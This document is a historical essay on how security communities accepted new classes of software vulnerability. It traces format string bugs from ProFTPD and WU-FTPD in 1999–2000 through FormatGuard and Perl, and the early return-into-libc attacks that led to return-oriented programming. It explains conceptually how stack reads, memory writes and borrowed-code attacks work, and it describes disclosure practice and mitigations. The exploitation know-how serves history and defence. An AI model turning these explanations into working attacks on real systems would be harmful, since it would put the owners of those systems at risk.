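# How security communities came to accept new classes of vulnerability

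## What a vulnerability class is and what it takes to accept one

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a rule a computer system should enforce, such as the rule that only the owner of an account may read its mail. A vulnerability class is a set of vulnerabilities that share the same broken assumption, whatever product they occur in. Buffer overflows are the best-known class. Most vulnerabilities repeat a known mistake in a new place, but occasionally somebody finds a kind of flaw that has no name yet, and the people who build and defend software have to decide how to treat it. Opinion about a class can change quickly, as it did with format string bugs, which came to light around 2000.

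A format string is a template that tells a printing function in the programming language C how to lay out its text. Many programmers let text from users serve as the template, because it worked and saved typing. In September 1999 Tymm Twillman, who was auditing the file server ProFTPD, found that this habit was unsafe and reported it, first to the maintainers and a Linux security list and later that month on the public mailing list BugTraq. A few other people then wrote attacks of the same kind but did not publish them at once. *FormatGuard* (2001), by Cowan, Barringer and colleagues, says that the problem became widely recognized only in June 2000, when attacks on common programs began to surface. One of them gave outsiders full control of machines running WU-FTPD, a widely used file server. *Hack Proofing Your Network, Second Edition*, a security handbook, attributes the shock less to the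 tens of thousands of exposed machines than to the fact that such bugs were "previously thought to be benign". In September 2000 LWN, a Linux news site, carried a message from someone who had found several more such bugs in one evening with a simple text search of source code.

### Flaws, techniques and broken assumptions

In the narrow sense, a vulnerability is one flaw in one product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public list of such flaws, define it by the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". Most policies are implicit, and the *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the main catalogue of weaknesses, locates them in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. When nobody has written the policy down, two people can agree on everything a program does and still disagree over whether it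 has a vulnerability. The term is also used more broadly, as in CyBOK's *Software Security*, a chapter of a reference work on cyber security, which applies "implementation vulnerability" to both a single flaw and a class of flaws.

An exploitation technique is a general way of turning a flaw into control of a program or disclosure of its data. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker strings together fragments of code already present in the program, but needs some other flaw to get started. A proof of concept is a demonstration, usually a program, that a claimed flaw has the claimed effect. It need not do any damage. If it can open the calculator program on someone else's machine, an attacker could use the same flaw to run a harmful program there.

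A mitigation makes a vulnerability class harder to exploit without removing every flaw in it. CyBOK gives the example of a check that a program stays inside the memory set aside for a list. A language designer can build in the check to prevent the flaw, a tester can use it to detect the flaw, and in a finished program it can block the attack though the flaw remains. Under the CVE rules, a way around an imperfect mitigation does not normally count as a vulnerability, so a technique that defeats a defence on millions of machines may never receive its own CVE number.

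The mistaken assumption behind a flaw is a better guide to its class than the damage it does. Cowan and colleagues describe the WU-FTPD bug as one that "acted almost like a buffer overflow, but wasn't". It gave the attacker the same control, but the programmer had made a different mistake, which needed a different repair. Suppose a hotel clerk gives a spare key to anyone who can state a guest's name and room number, assuming that only the guest knows both. A garage that releases a car to anyone who can name its owner and registration number has the same flaw, though the two businesses share no locks, staff or paperwork. Asking for proof of identity would help both businesses, while better locks would not. MITRE's glossary gives a computer example: a server admits machines from a trusted domain and checks where a caller comes from by using the internet's directory of names, but an attacker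 can forge the directory's response.

Ivan Krsul used this idea in his 1998 thesis, *Software vulnerability analysis*, which classified flaws by what programmers assume about the environment their programs run in. Bazaz and Arthur, in *On Vulnerabilities, Constraints and Assumptions*, went further and held that a program is vulnerable exactly when someone can violate a constraint or an assumption about the resources it uses. Their list for memory includes the assumptions that a program will not treat data as executable code and that printing routines will not treat input as a format string. WU-FTPD provides some support for this view. Its programmers wrote their own printing functions instead of using the standard ones, but they made the same assumption, so the new functions had the same flaw.

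It is less certain how sharply assumptions divide one class from another. Bazaz and Arthur cite earlier work by Matt Bishop, who showed that two older schemes put a single flaw under several headings. They argue that their own scheme avoids this problem because each assumption belongs to only one resource. MITRE accepts some overlap in its catalogue, and in October 2026 it added a relation for the uncommon entries that overlap (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026).

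Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, tried to define the notion exactly. They start from the gap between the language a programmer thinks in and the machine instructions the compiler produces. Let V be a program and V↓ its compiled form. An attacker A has an exploit if no surrounding program C, written in the programmer's own language, could make V behave as A makes V↓ behave. Every exploit therefore breaks the same assumption, that the compiled program can do only what the source language allows. The definition is precise, but it covers only the guarantees that a language provides.

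### Memory, caches and time

A running program keeps its instructions and data in memory, a long row of numbered cells. When one function calls another, the processor stores the return address, the position where it will resume afterwards, in a region of memory called the stack. The stack also holds the functions' working data, including buffers, which are fixed-size spaces for things like input. If the program copies more input into a buffer than it can hold, the surplus overwrites whatever lies beyond it, which may include the return address. If it does, the program resumes wherever the new value points. An accidental overwrite usually causes a crash, but an attacker who controls the new value may be able to choose what runs next.

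Programmers say that C trusts them, meaning that the language leaves such checks to them. C dates from the early 1970s, when machines were slow and checks took up significant computing time. Its standard does not define what happens when a program reaches outside a buffer, so, as Paykin and colleagues explain, the language guarantees nothing after that. In practice, compilers almost always allow the access silently. Bazaz and Arthur point out that neither the hardware nor the operating system enforces the buffer's limit either. C also relies on the programmer to use printing functions correctly, because these functions accept a varying number of items and have no way to check how many the caller passed or of what type.

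Other flaws involve no overwriting. A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data. A read from the nearest cache takes about a nanosecond, and a read from main memory can take a hundred times as long. The program gets the same value either way, so a cache seems to affect only speed.

But a program can measure the difference, and programs on one machine often share a cache. Suppose one program reads a memory location whose position depends on a secret, such as part of an encryption key. The read changes what the cache holds. A second program that times its own reads may be able to work out which location the first one used, and so learn something about the key. A side channel is a path through which information leaks by a timing or physical effect rather than through a program's output. A password check that stops at the first wrong character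 also creates one, because it runs slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right. Other activity on the machine adds noise to each measurement, so attackers repeat the measurement and average the results.

### Four questions

A dispute over a new kind of flaw is usually several disputes at once, about whether the effect exists, whether it matters for security, whether it is new, and how severe it is. All four questions apply to every case below. The answers vary independently, since a real effect can be new but harmless, or can have been known for years and still do serious damage.

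A demonstration shows that the effect exists, and it is most convincing when someone other than the finder repeats it on separate equipment. A failed attempt to repeat it is weaker evidence, because the effect may depend on one model of processor or one version of a program. *Understanding CVD*, from CERT/CC, a coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University, separates validating a report from deciding how urgent it is.

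To show that an effect matters for security, a finder has to name the rule it breaks. Under the CVE rules, behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and physical attacks should not count unless the product has some feature, claim or policy against them. Before 2000, prevailing opinion misjudged the security impact of format strings. Even when everyone has seen an effect, the decision about whether it breaks a rule can seem odd. Paykin and colleagues describe a password check that an attacker's code can make print its own secret. By their definition this is not an exploit, because the secret is a constant in the program, nothing in C guarantees that it stays hidden, and an ordinary C program could have printed the same words.

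Showing that a class is new requires searching earlier work, and even then "new" has more than one meaning. *FormatGuard* first dates the discovery of format bugs to June 2000, then a page later credits Twillman with the first known discovery in 1999. June 2000 is when the bugs were recognized as a class. A type of vulnerability can also become new without any change in the code. The CVE rules allow for this, and mention cryptographic algorithms that became insecure as computers grew faster and plain-text protocols that people once found acceptable.

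Severity depends on how many systems have the flaw, what they protect and how hard the attack is. Published scores reflect only some of these factors. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams also need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's finding that attackers consistently exploit only about 1.4 percent of vulnerabilities.

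People seldom say which question they are answering. A vendor who calls a finding "theoretical" may mean that nobody has shown the effect, that it breaks no rule, or that no attacker would bother with it. A finder who answers the wrong objection will not persuade the vendor.

### Who decides, and where they record it

The person who finds a flaw, called the finder, usually also reports it. The report goes to the vendor, which makes the product, or, for open-source software, to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Deployers, the organisations that run the software, have to install the fix. When many vendors are involved, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has done this work since 1988, can pass information between them. Public mailing lists let strangers test a claim within hours. Academic conferences are slower, and their reviewers care a good deal about novelty, which may matter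 little to a maintainer trying to fix a server.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after an agreed delay, called the embargo, so the vendor has time to prepare a fix. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises maintainers to draw up an embargo list and develop patches in private. This practice is a convention, and the CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy. Vendors do not always welcome a report. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) compares newcomers' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial and anger.

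This arrangement works less well for a new class, because the broken assumption may not belong to any particular vendor. CERT/CC faced this problem when it published a note on machine-learning classifiers that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make any such classifier give a wrong answer. The inventors of the method could not fix deployed products, and CERT/CC had no easy way to tell which products contained such a classifier.

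Two public catalogues record the results. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each individual vulnerability a number. It began in 1999 with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000, by the count of Rijo (2026), in *CVE*. Cornelißen reports one tally of 97,664 entries for 2026 by mid-November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of weakness. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains the division of labour: the type has a CWE number, and a specific flaw in a specific product, once public, gets a CVE number. Every format string bug can thus have its own CVE number while all of them share the type CWE-134. In October 2026 CWE held 956 weaknesses, roughly one for every hundred vulnerabilities that entered CVE that year, which suggests how rarely a finding needs a new type. (MITRE uses "class" more narrowly, for one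 level of generality within CWE.)

The organisations that assign CVE numbers are often vendors, and the vendor usually has the first chance to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If it denies that an unpublished flaw is one, whoever requested the number has to go through a dispute procedure. Each CVE record must also include a type or cause, normally by reference to CWE, which is awkward when no CWE entry fits the flaw. Under the rules, an organisation that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a number anyway, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under a common name. If a consensus develops, the CVE Program must consider whether to change its rules. A flaw can therefore have a number well before people agree that it is a vulnerability, and some records are tagged "disputed".

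## Buffer overflows and format strings, 1972 to 2005

Specialists knew about buffer overflows for more than twenty years before most programmers treated them as a security problem. The Anderson report, a computer security planning study that James P. Anderson wrote for the United States Air Force in 1972, describes an operating system that copied data for its users without properly checking the addresses they gave. A user could overwrite part of the system with their own code and take control of the machine.

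Ordinary programs had similar faults, and programmers mostly tolerated them. In a message that McVoy (2022) quotes, Douglas McIlroy, who worked on early Unix, recalls a test by Dennis Ritchie, the designer of C. Ritchie fed a 2,000-character line to every program in one of the system's main directories, and many crashed. McIlroy says that this surprised nobody and that nobody repaired the programs afterward. The usual excuse was that real input never contained such long lines.

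In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program by the Cornell student Robert Tappan Morris, spread across the internet by several routes. One was a buffer overflow in the finger service, which gave out information about a machine's users. The worm infected an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the network. Administrators repaired the service, but few people knew how to use an overflow to take control of a program until 1996, when Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, published *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit*, a step-by-step guide, in the hacker magazine Phrack. In March 2001, *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, by scut of the hacker group TESO, put the number of buffer overflow exploits at a few thousand.

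### The public exploit as proof

Levy also moderated BugTraq from 1996. Scott Chasin had started the list in 1993 because he thought that CERT and the other existing institutions were failing, and its policy was to publish flaws regardless of how the vendor responded. Levy later said that vendors were not producing patches then, so subscribers concentrated on repairing the software themselves. By February 2000 the list had more than 40,000 subscribers. When somebody posted an exploit, a program that carries out an attack, any subscriber with the affected software could try it, and if it worked, the vendor's denial carried little weight.

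The L0pht, a group of hackers who met in a Boston loft, turned the dismissal of vulnerabilities as "theoretical" into a slogan. *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!* (2017), from the volunteer-run vulnerability database OSVDB, traces the slogan's history. An archived page of the group's website attributes the sentence "That vulnerability is completely theoretical" to Microsoft, and below it is the group's reply, "making the theoretical practical since 1992". Weld Pond, a member of the group, recalled that a Microsoft spokesperson had made the remark and that the group wrote an exploit in response. He dated the slogan to about 1995 and the group's formation to 1992.

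His colleague Mudge remembered it differently. In his account, the phrase came soon after a magazine article in which Microsoft called L0phtCrack, the group's program for recovering Windows passwords, a theoretical risk. In July 1997, two years after Weld Pond's date, the group sent BugTraq an angry reply to an article of this kind, objecting to a claim that breaking the passwords would take some 5,000 years (L0pht, 1997). Nobody has confirmed which flaw Microsoft was talking about, and the attribution to Microsoft rests on the group's own page and memories. These are good evidence of how the L0pht saw vendors, but weaker evidence of what Microsoft said.

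OSVDB also reproduces an exchange about Sendmail, a widely used mail server. At the top of an exploit for version 8.7.5, Mudge wrote that Sendmail's author, Eric Allman, had told him in person that this version contained no buffer overflows. This is again only Mudge's side of the conversation, but readers could verify the overflow from the exploit, which included a comment naming the faulty function.

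### How a template can read and alter memory

A printing function in C takes a template followed by the values to print. It copies ordinary characters in the template straight to the output. When it reaches a directive, a short code that starts with a percent sign, it fetches the next value and prints it in the form the directive specifies, for example as a whole number. On the machines of the time, the values usually sat one after another on the stack. The function cannot detect how many there are, so if the template contains three directives and the caller passed only one value, it also prints whatever is in the next two places on the stack.

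This rarely matters when the programmer writes the template. But if the program uses a visitor's text as the template, the visitor can include directives that print parts of the stack the programmer never meant to print. Some directives treat the value on the stack as an address and print the text stored there. The visitor's own text is often on the stack, so the visitor may be able to supply the address and read memory elsewhere in the program.

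C also has a format directive that writes the number of characters printed so far to an address the caller supplies, which lets a programmer track the length of the output. An attacker who can influence both the count and the address can change a value in the program's memory, such as a return address or a record of which user is logged in.

The fix is a small change in which the programmer supplies a fixed template that means "print one piece of text" and passes the visitor's text as the value. The safe and unsafe versions produce the same output for text without percent signs, so ordinary testing does not distinguish them.

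According to scut, the underlying fault is a "channeling problem", in which data and instructions share one channel and only special characters distinguish them. His other examples include the stack, which holds both data and return addresses, and telephone systems that carried control tones on the same line as voices, so that a caller who could produce the tones could take control of the line. By this account, format string bugs and buffer overflows are related, but limiting the length of the visitor's text, which can prevent an overflow, doesn't remove the directives in it.

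### From a crash to an attack, 1990 to 1999

Miller, Fredriksen and So, researchers at the University of Wisconsin, came across the format string bug about a decade before it had a name. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), they fed random characters to the standard programs of several versions of Unix and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of the programs on each. One crash was in the C shell, a program for typing commands. When the shell could not find an earlier command that the user had asked it to repeat, it put the user's text into an error message, and its error routine then used that message as a template. The random text happened to contain a formatting directive, which the routine tried to follow, and the shell crashed. The researchers described this as an interaction between two parts of the shell. They were studying reliability and looking for crashes,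 so they had no particular reason to ask what else the directive could have done.

Bowman (2000) says in *Format string attacks* that people had theorized about such attacks for many years before any appeared. If so, the theorizing had little effect on how programmers worked.

Tymm Twillman's posts about ProFTPD contain the earliest public attack with a firm date. On 17 September 1999, he published a fix in *proftpd 1.2.0pre6 patch* (Twillman 1999) and said he was withholding the exploit to give people time to install the fix. He published the exploit three days later in *Exploit for proftpd 1.2.0pre6*. It overwrote the server's record of the current user's identity, and he wrote that someone with an ordinary account on the machine could then trivially gain full control. He deliberately did nothing to make the attack easier for anonymous visitors.

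Twillman understood the mechanism well and warned that nastier attacks were possible, but he presented the problem as a flaw in one server and did not suggest that readers look for it elsewhere. The archive shows no reply to his message, which appears in the middle of a long discussion about how to fix all buffer overflows. One participant in that discussion was Crispin Cowan, who later led the work on FormatGuard. In a postscript, Twillman corrected some of his earlier statements about a different problem in WU-FTPD, the server whose own format string bug caused the alarm nine months later.

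The sources disagree about these dates. In his paper, scut writes that the class has been public since June 1999, three months before Twillman's posts, but he names no event from that month. The date may refer to something that circulated earlier among a few people, or it may be a mistake. He also credits a hacker called tf8 with the first format string exploit. The WU-FTPD exploit that tf8 released is dated 15 October 1999 in its opening comment, nearly four weeks after Twillman's posts, though tf8 could have written earlier ones. September 1999 is the safer starting point for the public history.

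The same comment describes the program as a very private version, not for distribution. If the date is right, somebody could break into WU-FTPD servers for eight months before the software's maintainers heard of the flaw.

### WU-FTPD, June 2000

On 7 June 2000 the security researcher Michal Zalewski spent twenty minutes on the source code of WU-FTPD 2.6.0, the version that tf8's program attacked. In *Yet another heap overflow in wu-ftpd and so on*, Zalewski (2000) explains that he searched for a few functions that often cause overflows. He found one overflow that might or might not be exploitable and another that somebody had already discovered, and he noted that he was ignoring many other dangerous functions. The same source code contained the format string bug, which a search for overflows would not be expected to find.

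The exploit reached BugTraq on the night of 22 to 23 June. Bernhard Rosenkraenzer of Red Hat, a Linux company, quickly posted a repair but said he had not verified it because the exploit had never worked for him. His changes limited how much text the server would copy, which is the repair for a buffer overflow. Jacobowitz (2000), a developer for the Debian version of Linux, answered that these changes "don't apply to the problem". The server already restricted a visitor's input to 512 characters, and the buffer held about 2,000. His own patch changed four lines, adding a fixed template to each.

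Jacobowitz also asked whether anyone still notified vendors. "Seems so", replied Meissner (2000) of Caldera, another Linux company, presumably meaning that nobody did. While testing the patch, Meissner noticed the same fault in two client programs for connecting to file servers. Both treated the server's reply as a template, so a hostile server might be able to attack users who connected to it.

That day, a hacker using the name Lamagra gave the list its first explanation of the bug in *ftpd* (Argamal, 2000). He traced a visitor's command through three of the server's functions to the point where it became the template. He also mentioned an exploit he had written earlier for ProFTPD, and warned that a feature of ProFTPD reopened its old bug on a few systems.

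A week after the release, some readers were still unconvinced. On 29 June a subscriber, Eric Hines, reported that the published programs only crashed for him, even after he had corrected one, and asked whether anyone was sure a working version existed. Two days later scut (2000) answered that both programs worked after some adjustment and that better ones were in circulation. He attributed some of the failures to WU-FTPD's own printing function, which some copies of the server used in place of the system's and which did not support the directives the attack needed. Hines's failure was weak evidence against the flaw because it reflected particular copies of the server and particular exploits.

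CERT Coordination Center's *Format string input validation error in wu-ftpd site_exec() function* (2000) records that attackers were using a format string bug in WU-FTPD to gain full control of servers. According to the note, the flaw appeared to have been there since version 2.0, in 1993. A related flaw, in the call that sets a program's name in the system's list of running programs, went back further, to an ancestor of several file servers. Both were in source code that anyone could read. The note adds that a server derived from an even earlier version of that ancestor had "for some reason" never contained serious bugs of this type.

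### The search that followed

Once people knew what to look for, they found it quickly. H D Moore, a security researcher, spent the following weekend checking programs he suspected, and described to BugTraq a "seemingly-unknown" problem with the function that writes to the system log. He withheld the programs' names until their maintainers had replied. Evans (2000) thought this pointless on a list devoted to full disclosure, since attackers would already be searching. Evans named two programs with the flaw, based on the source code on his own machine. One of them, rpc.statd, was part of the system for sharing files over a network. CERT/CC issued an alert about it in August, and scut lists it among the most exploited flaws of the year. Evans bet that the problem was widespread and that people would still be finding new cases in a few years.

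On 18 July, Bouchareine (2000), in *[Paper] Format bugs*, explained to the list in general terms how the attacks worked. Three days later, in a message that Glass (2000) quotes, Theo de Raadt, founder of the OpenBSD operating system, reported that he and two colleagues had audited their whole source tree for the pattern. They had checked the standard printing, error and logging functions, and any functions of their own that passed text to these.

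Bouchareine's paper also had a consequence for StackGuard, a mitigation for buffer overflows. StackGuard places a check value next to each return address and stops the program if the value has changed by the time the function finishes. In *StackGuard with ... Re* (2000), the programmer Alan DeKok pointed out that this tacitly assumes the attacker cannot read the stack. A format string bug lets the attacker read the stack and learn the check value, and StackGuard cannot detect this because reading changes nothing. Cowan, StackGuard's author, replied that attackers still mostly worked blind but that the new method had "the potential to change that". DeKok stressed that the method was not the classic overflow and seemed to be new.

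The story reached the general press in September. In a CNET report, *Unix, Linux computers vulnerable to damaging new attacks*, Shankland (2000) described "a new class of vulnerabilities". Levy estimated that experts had announced six or seven cases in recent weeks. The most worrying was in the locale system, which lets programs print their messages in different languages. A program looks up the translation of a message in a catalogue and may use that text as a template. An attacker who can make the program use a different catalogue controls the template, even if the programmer never passed user text to a printing function.

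Iván Arce, president of the security company Core SDI, had found the locale flaw on a Sun server, then realized it affected nearly every kind of Unix. He told 18 companies that he would publish on 11 September. Red Hat, Debian and Conectiva released their own advisories before then. Preston Brown of Red Hat attributed this to a misunderstanding. Since anyone could now guess that other systems had the same flaw, Arce published immediately. Levy worried that after slips like this, people who found flaws would stop trusting vendors and publish without warning them. Preparing fixes in private is harder for a flaw in a convention that every vendor follows than for one in a server with a single maintainer, because the first vendor to publish reveals the flaw in all the others' systems.

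Later that month Evans wrote *Format strings* (2000), the message mentioned above about several bugs he had found in one evening with a simple text search. He pointed out that he had searched only for the function that writes to the system log, and not for the ordinary printing functions. He concluded that attackers must have a small stockpile of unpublished bugs from similar searches. He also told the maintainers of internet servers to check their code before someone like him exposed their bugs on BugTraq. In October, Pynnönen's *PHP remote format string vulnerabilities* (2000) reported the flaw in the error logging of PHP, a language that many websites used.

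In March 2001 scut compared the new class with the old one.

| | Buffer overflow | Format string |
|---|---|---|
| Public since | mid-1980s | June 1999 |
| Danger recognized | 1990s | June 2000 |
| Number of exploits | a few thousand | a few dozen |
| Regarded as | security threat | programming bug |
| Ease of spotting | sometimes very difficult | easy |

The Anderson report shows that the first date given for overflows is more than a decade too late, and the first date for format strings is doubtful, as discussed above. Even with Twillman's date, only nine months passed between the first public format string attack and general alarm. Overflows took far longer to cause general alarm, although the Morris worm had done more visible damage than any format string exploit. Experience with overflows probably helped people recognize the danger of format strings. In 2000, the readers of a large mailing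 list already knew what control over a return address meant and only had to learn a new way of getting it.

### The bug and its consequences

Very few people seem to have doubted that the bug was real. Anyone who knew C could see that the line of code used a visitor's text as the format string. When Twillman reported the bug to ProFTPD, a new version was ready within days.

Programmers had underestimated the consequences of a stray percent sign. They knew it could garble a message or crash a program, but they regarded this as merely untidy. The directive that writes to memory is obscure, and a programmer can easily use C for years without needing it. The description "programming bug" in scut's table suggests that the older attitude persisted after the wave of break-ins.

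Expecting overflows also hindered the people who were looking for flaws. Zalewski searched for overflows and found them. Rosenkraenzer had the exploit but still repaired an overflow that did not exist. Neither was careless by the standards of the time. The evidence resembled the overflows they already knew, which suggested a plausible repair, and Jacobowitz could reject that repair only by tracing what the program did with the text.

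It is harder to explain why Twillman's exploit had so little effect, since it demonstrated everything that mattered about the class. *Hack Proofing Your Network* even calls the later WU-FTPD exploit the first demonstration that format string bugs were exploitable, though Twillman's message had already shown this. Part of the reason is probably that his attack was easy only for someone who already had an account on the machine, while the WU-FTPD attack worked for strangers on any server that accepted anonymous logins, as many did by default. His message also gave other maintainers no reason to check their own code. Moore and Evans gave them one within a week in June 2000.

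The L0pht's quarrel with vendors was therefore different. In the messages from 1999 and 2000, vendors argued about how to fix the bug and who should have told them about it, and Hines questioned whether a particular exploit worked, but none of them called this class of vulnerability theoretical. It had been publicly visible for years, though hardly anyone had considered it.

### Warnings, FormatGuard and type qualifiers

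The tools that followed relied on the fact that a format string bug is visible in the source, as a template that comes from the wrong place. A buffer overflow can depend on lengths that are known only when a program runs, and experienced auditors miss some overflows. scut argued that if a tool had a complete list of the functions that accept a template and found no misuse of them, the code would be free of format string bugs, a guarantee no tool could give for overflows.

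The condition about knowing every function is hard to meet because programmers often write their own functions, called wrappers, that accept a template and pass it to a standard printing function. DeKok's PScan, an early scanner, looked for suspicious calls to functions on a list, so somebody had to add each wrapper to that list. In WU-FTPD the faulty call was to a wrapper, and Shankar (2001) notes in *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities* that the call was in a different file from the standard function that eventually used the text.

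*Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities with Type Qualifiers* (Shankar, Talwar and colleagues, 2001) solved this by tracking how data moves through a program. Its system labels each piece of data "tainted" if an outsider might control it and "untainted" otherwise. Untainted data may go anywhere tainted data may go, but the reverse is not allowed, a rule written as untainted ≤ tainted. Whenever the program passes a value from x to y, the system records the constraint label(x) ≤ label(y). Network input starts as tainted, and the template of a standard printing function must be untainted.

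Suppose a visitor's text passes through the variables a and b and ends up as a template. The constraints are then

tainted ≤ label(a) ≤ label(b) ≤ untainted.

No labels for a and b can satisfy the constraints, because tainted ≤ untainted is false, so the system reports a possible bug without running the program. The programmer labels the standard functions once, and the system infers the labels inside wrappers. In tests on several real packages, it found bugs that the researchers had not known about and almost always raised few false alarms.

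FormatGuard, which Cowan and colleagues released in May 2001, checks calls to printing functions while the program is running. It replaces each call with a version that counts the values the caller passed and compares that count with the number of directives in the template. If there are more directives than values, FormatGuard treats the call as an attack. Vulnerable calls usually pass no values, so even one directive is enough for FormatGuard to detect the attack.

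FormatGuard is only a mitigation. Shankar (2001) noted that it protects only programs recompiled with it, does not cover wrappers such as the one in WU-FTPD, and still lets an attacker shut the program down. But it adds little overhead and needs almost no human effort, and Shankar concluded that the two approaches complement each other.

Compilers took over the simplest check for format string vulnerabilities. GCC, the GNU project's compiler, can warn about a call whose format string is not fixed text, and programmers can tell it which wrapper functions to check in the same way. These warnings reach programmers who have never heard of this class of vulnerability, at the moment they make the mistake. The GNU C library, which includes the standard printing functions, can also refuse some dangerous format strings at run time.

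### Perl and the later record

Almost all of this work concerned C. Other languages also have printing functions that use templates, and in June 2002 Steve Christey, who worked on CVE at MITRE, began to ask whether Perl programs had the same flaw. He recounts in *Format String Vulnerabilities in Perl Programs* (2005) that his first search for examples failed. In September 2002 Jean-loup Gailly independently reported one in a web server, and Christey soon had three examples.

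The consequences were different in Perl, which manages memory for the programmer, so a directive cannot normally reach a return address. An attacker could still make a program print enough padding to fill the disk, or change a value the program had passed to the printing function. Christey gives the example of a program that records in a variable whether a user still needs to log in. If the program passes that variable to a printing function along with a template from the user, the user may be able to set the variable to zero and skip the login.

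Some developers doubted that format string flaws in Perl had serious consequences. In a statement that Christey prints, a Perl developer said that the issues were not "a substantial security hole in perl itself", though future versions might check templates more strictly. The developer of one affected script, which handled requests to cancel newsgroup articles, thought an attack difficult because only trusted people could send such requests. Both had a point. The first statement was about the language, while Christey's main concern was with programs written in it. Christey himself suspected that the flaw was less frequent in Perl and PHP than in C, but said that nobody had looked hard enough to be sure.

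Christey wrote his draft in 2002 but did not publish it until December 2005. A few days before it appeared, Jack Louis of Dyad Security had reported a format string bug in Webmin, a Perl program for administering servers. Louis then showed that an error in the Perl interpreter, which is written in C, could let an attacker use such a bug to alter memory and run code. The Webmin and interpreter bugs received separate CVE numbers. Christey warned that fixing the interpreter would reduce the harm but not eliminate this class of vulnerability, because programs would still be using outsiders' text as format strings.

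Evans won his bet of June 2000. Format string bugs were the ninth most commonly reported type of flaw between 2001 and 2006, and by June 2007 the CVE list included roughly 500 affected programs. Format string bugs have since become much less prominent. MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses has three entries for buffer overflows and none for format strings.

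## Return-oriented programming, 1997 to today

The computer scientist Hovav Shacham coined the term "return-oriented programming" in 2007. He showed that an attacker who controls the stack, for example through a buffer overflow, can perform any computation with fragments of the program's own code. By then hackers had been publishing simpler attacks of the same kind for ten years. Few people disputed that the attacks worked, so the arguments were about whether Shacham's result was new and whether it mattered in practice.

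### W^X and the belief behind it

In a classic buffer overflow attack, the altered return address points to machine code that the attacker has supplied, usually in the same input. W^X, short for "write xor execute", is a mitigation that stops this code from running. The operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so the processor will not run code an attacker has just written to memory. Microsoft calls its version Data Execution Prevention (DEP), and AMD calls the supporting processor feature NX, for "no execute".

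W^X leaves the overflow in place, but it also works against undiscovered overflows. According to *Return-Oriented Programming* (Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, 2012), security specialists knew that W^X was not foolproof but had enough confidence in it that Intel and AMD changed their processors to support it, and Windows, Mac OS X, Linux and OpenBSD all adopted it. This confidence depended on the assumption that an attacker who cannot add code to a program cannot make it run a computation of their own. Stefan Savage, who later worked with Shacham, stated the objection in UC San Diego's press release *Good Code, Bad Computations* (2008): "simply keeping out bad code is not sufficient to keep out bad computation".

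The assumption fails because a function ends with a return instruction, which takes the next address from the stack and makes the processor continue there. An attacker who can overwrite the stack can leave a list of addresses on it, each pointing to a fragment of the program's own code that ends in a return. Each fragment does a small piece of work, and its return then sends the processor to the next fragment on the list. The list serves as the attacker's program, but the processor handles it only as data. Every instruction that runs comes from memory marked executable, so the attack never violates W^X. The press release compares this to picking words and phrases out of a 700-page book and assembling them into an unrelated 50-page story.

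### Borrowed functions and borrowed fragments, 1997 to 2005

Solar Designer, a Russian security researcher, was the first to publish a working attack of this family, and had also written the defence it defeated. That defence was a patch, which Solar Designer maintained, that made the stack non-executable in Linux. It protected only the stack because the x86 processors in most personal computers could not then forbid execution page by page. In *Non-executable stack patch*, sent to Linux developers in June 1997, Solar Designer (1997) called the patch "by no means a complete solution" and described a way around it. Nearly every Unix program loads libc, the standard C library, which includes a function that runs any command it receives. An attacker could overwrite the return address with the address of that function. This became known as a return-into-libc attack.

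Solar Designer had not tried the attack in June. He defended the patch by arguing that an attacker would need to know the exact version of the library. An attacker who guessed wrong in a malicious web page would only crash the visitor's browser, and might not get another try if the visitor stayed away. In August he posted a working exploit to BugTraq in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* (1997). The fix moved the libraries to addresses that contain a zero byte. C uses a zero byte to mark the end of a string, so an overflow that copies a string usually stops there, before it has written the rest of the attack.

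In January 1998 Rafal Wojtczuk published a way around the improved patch. Solar Designer thanked him in a reply and praised his idea of returning into a text-copying function that the attacked program was likely to use already. He ended by telling confused readers that the patch could be bypassed, that there was still a reason to use it, and that administrators should still fix known overflows.

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, was less tolerant of a partial defence. In August 1998 Alan Cox, another leading Linux developer, said that he had run machines with the patch for months. Torvalds asked what Cox would do when somebody pointed a return address into shared library code and posted the attack for others to use. Such an attack had already been public for a year. Torvalds and Solar Designer agreed that a determined attacker could get past the patch, but Torvalds called it "security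 by obscurity", while Solar Designer valued it because it made attacks slower and less reliable.

Many administrators had not followed this discussion. In May 1999 Elias Levy corrected several people who had told BugTraq that a non-executable stack solved the problem. He still explained how to turn it on, because some protection was better than none.

Two months earlier, McDonald (1999), in *Defeating Solaris/SPARC Non-Executable Stack Protection*, had applied the method to Sun's SPARC processors, whose design differs greatly from x86. He found a way to make one borrowed function return into another. In one exploit, a library function copied his own code from the protected stack to a region where Solaris, Sun's operating system, still allowed execution. McDonald thought the protection would stop most intruders but that "moderately competent intruders will probably be able to bypass it". In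 May 2000 Tim Newsham posted a chain of several library calls for x86. He had not seen anyone else do this on x86, according to a message quoted by Nate Eldredge.

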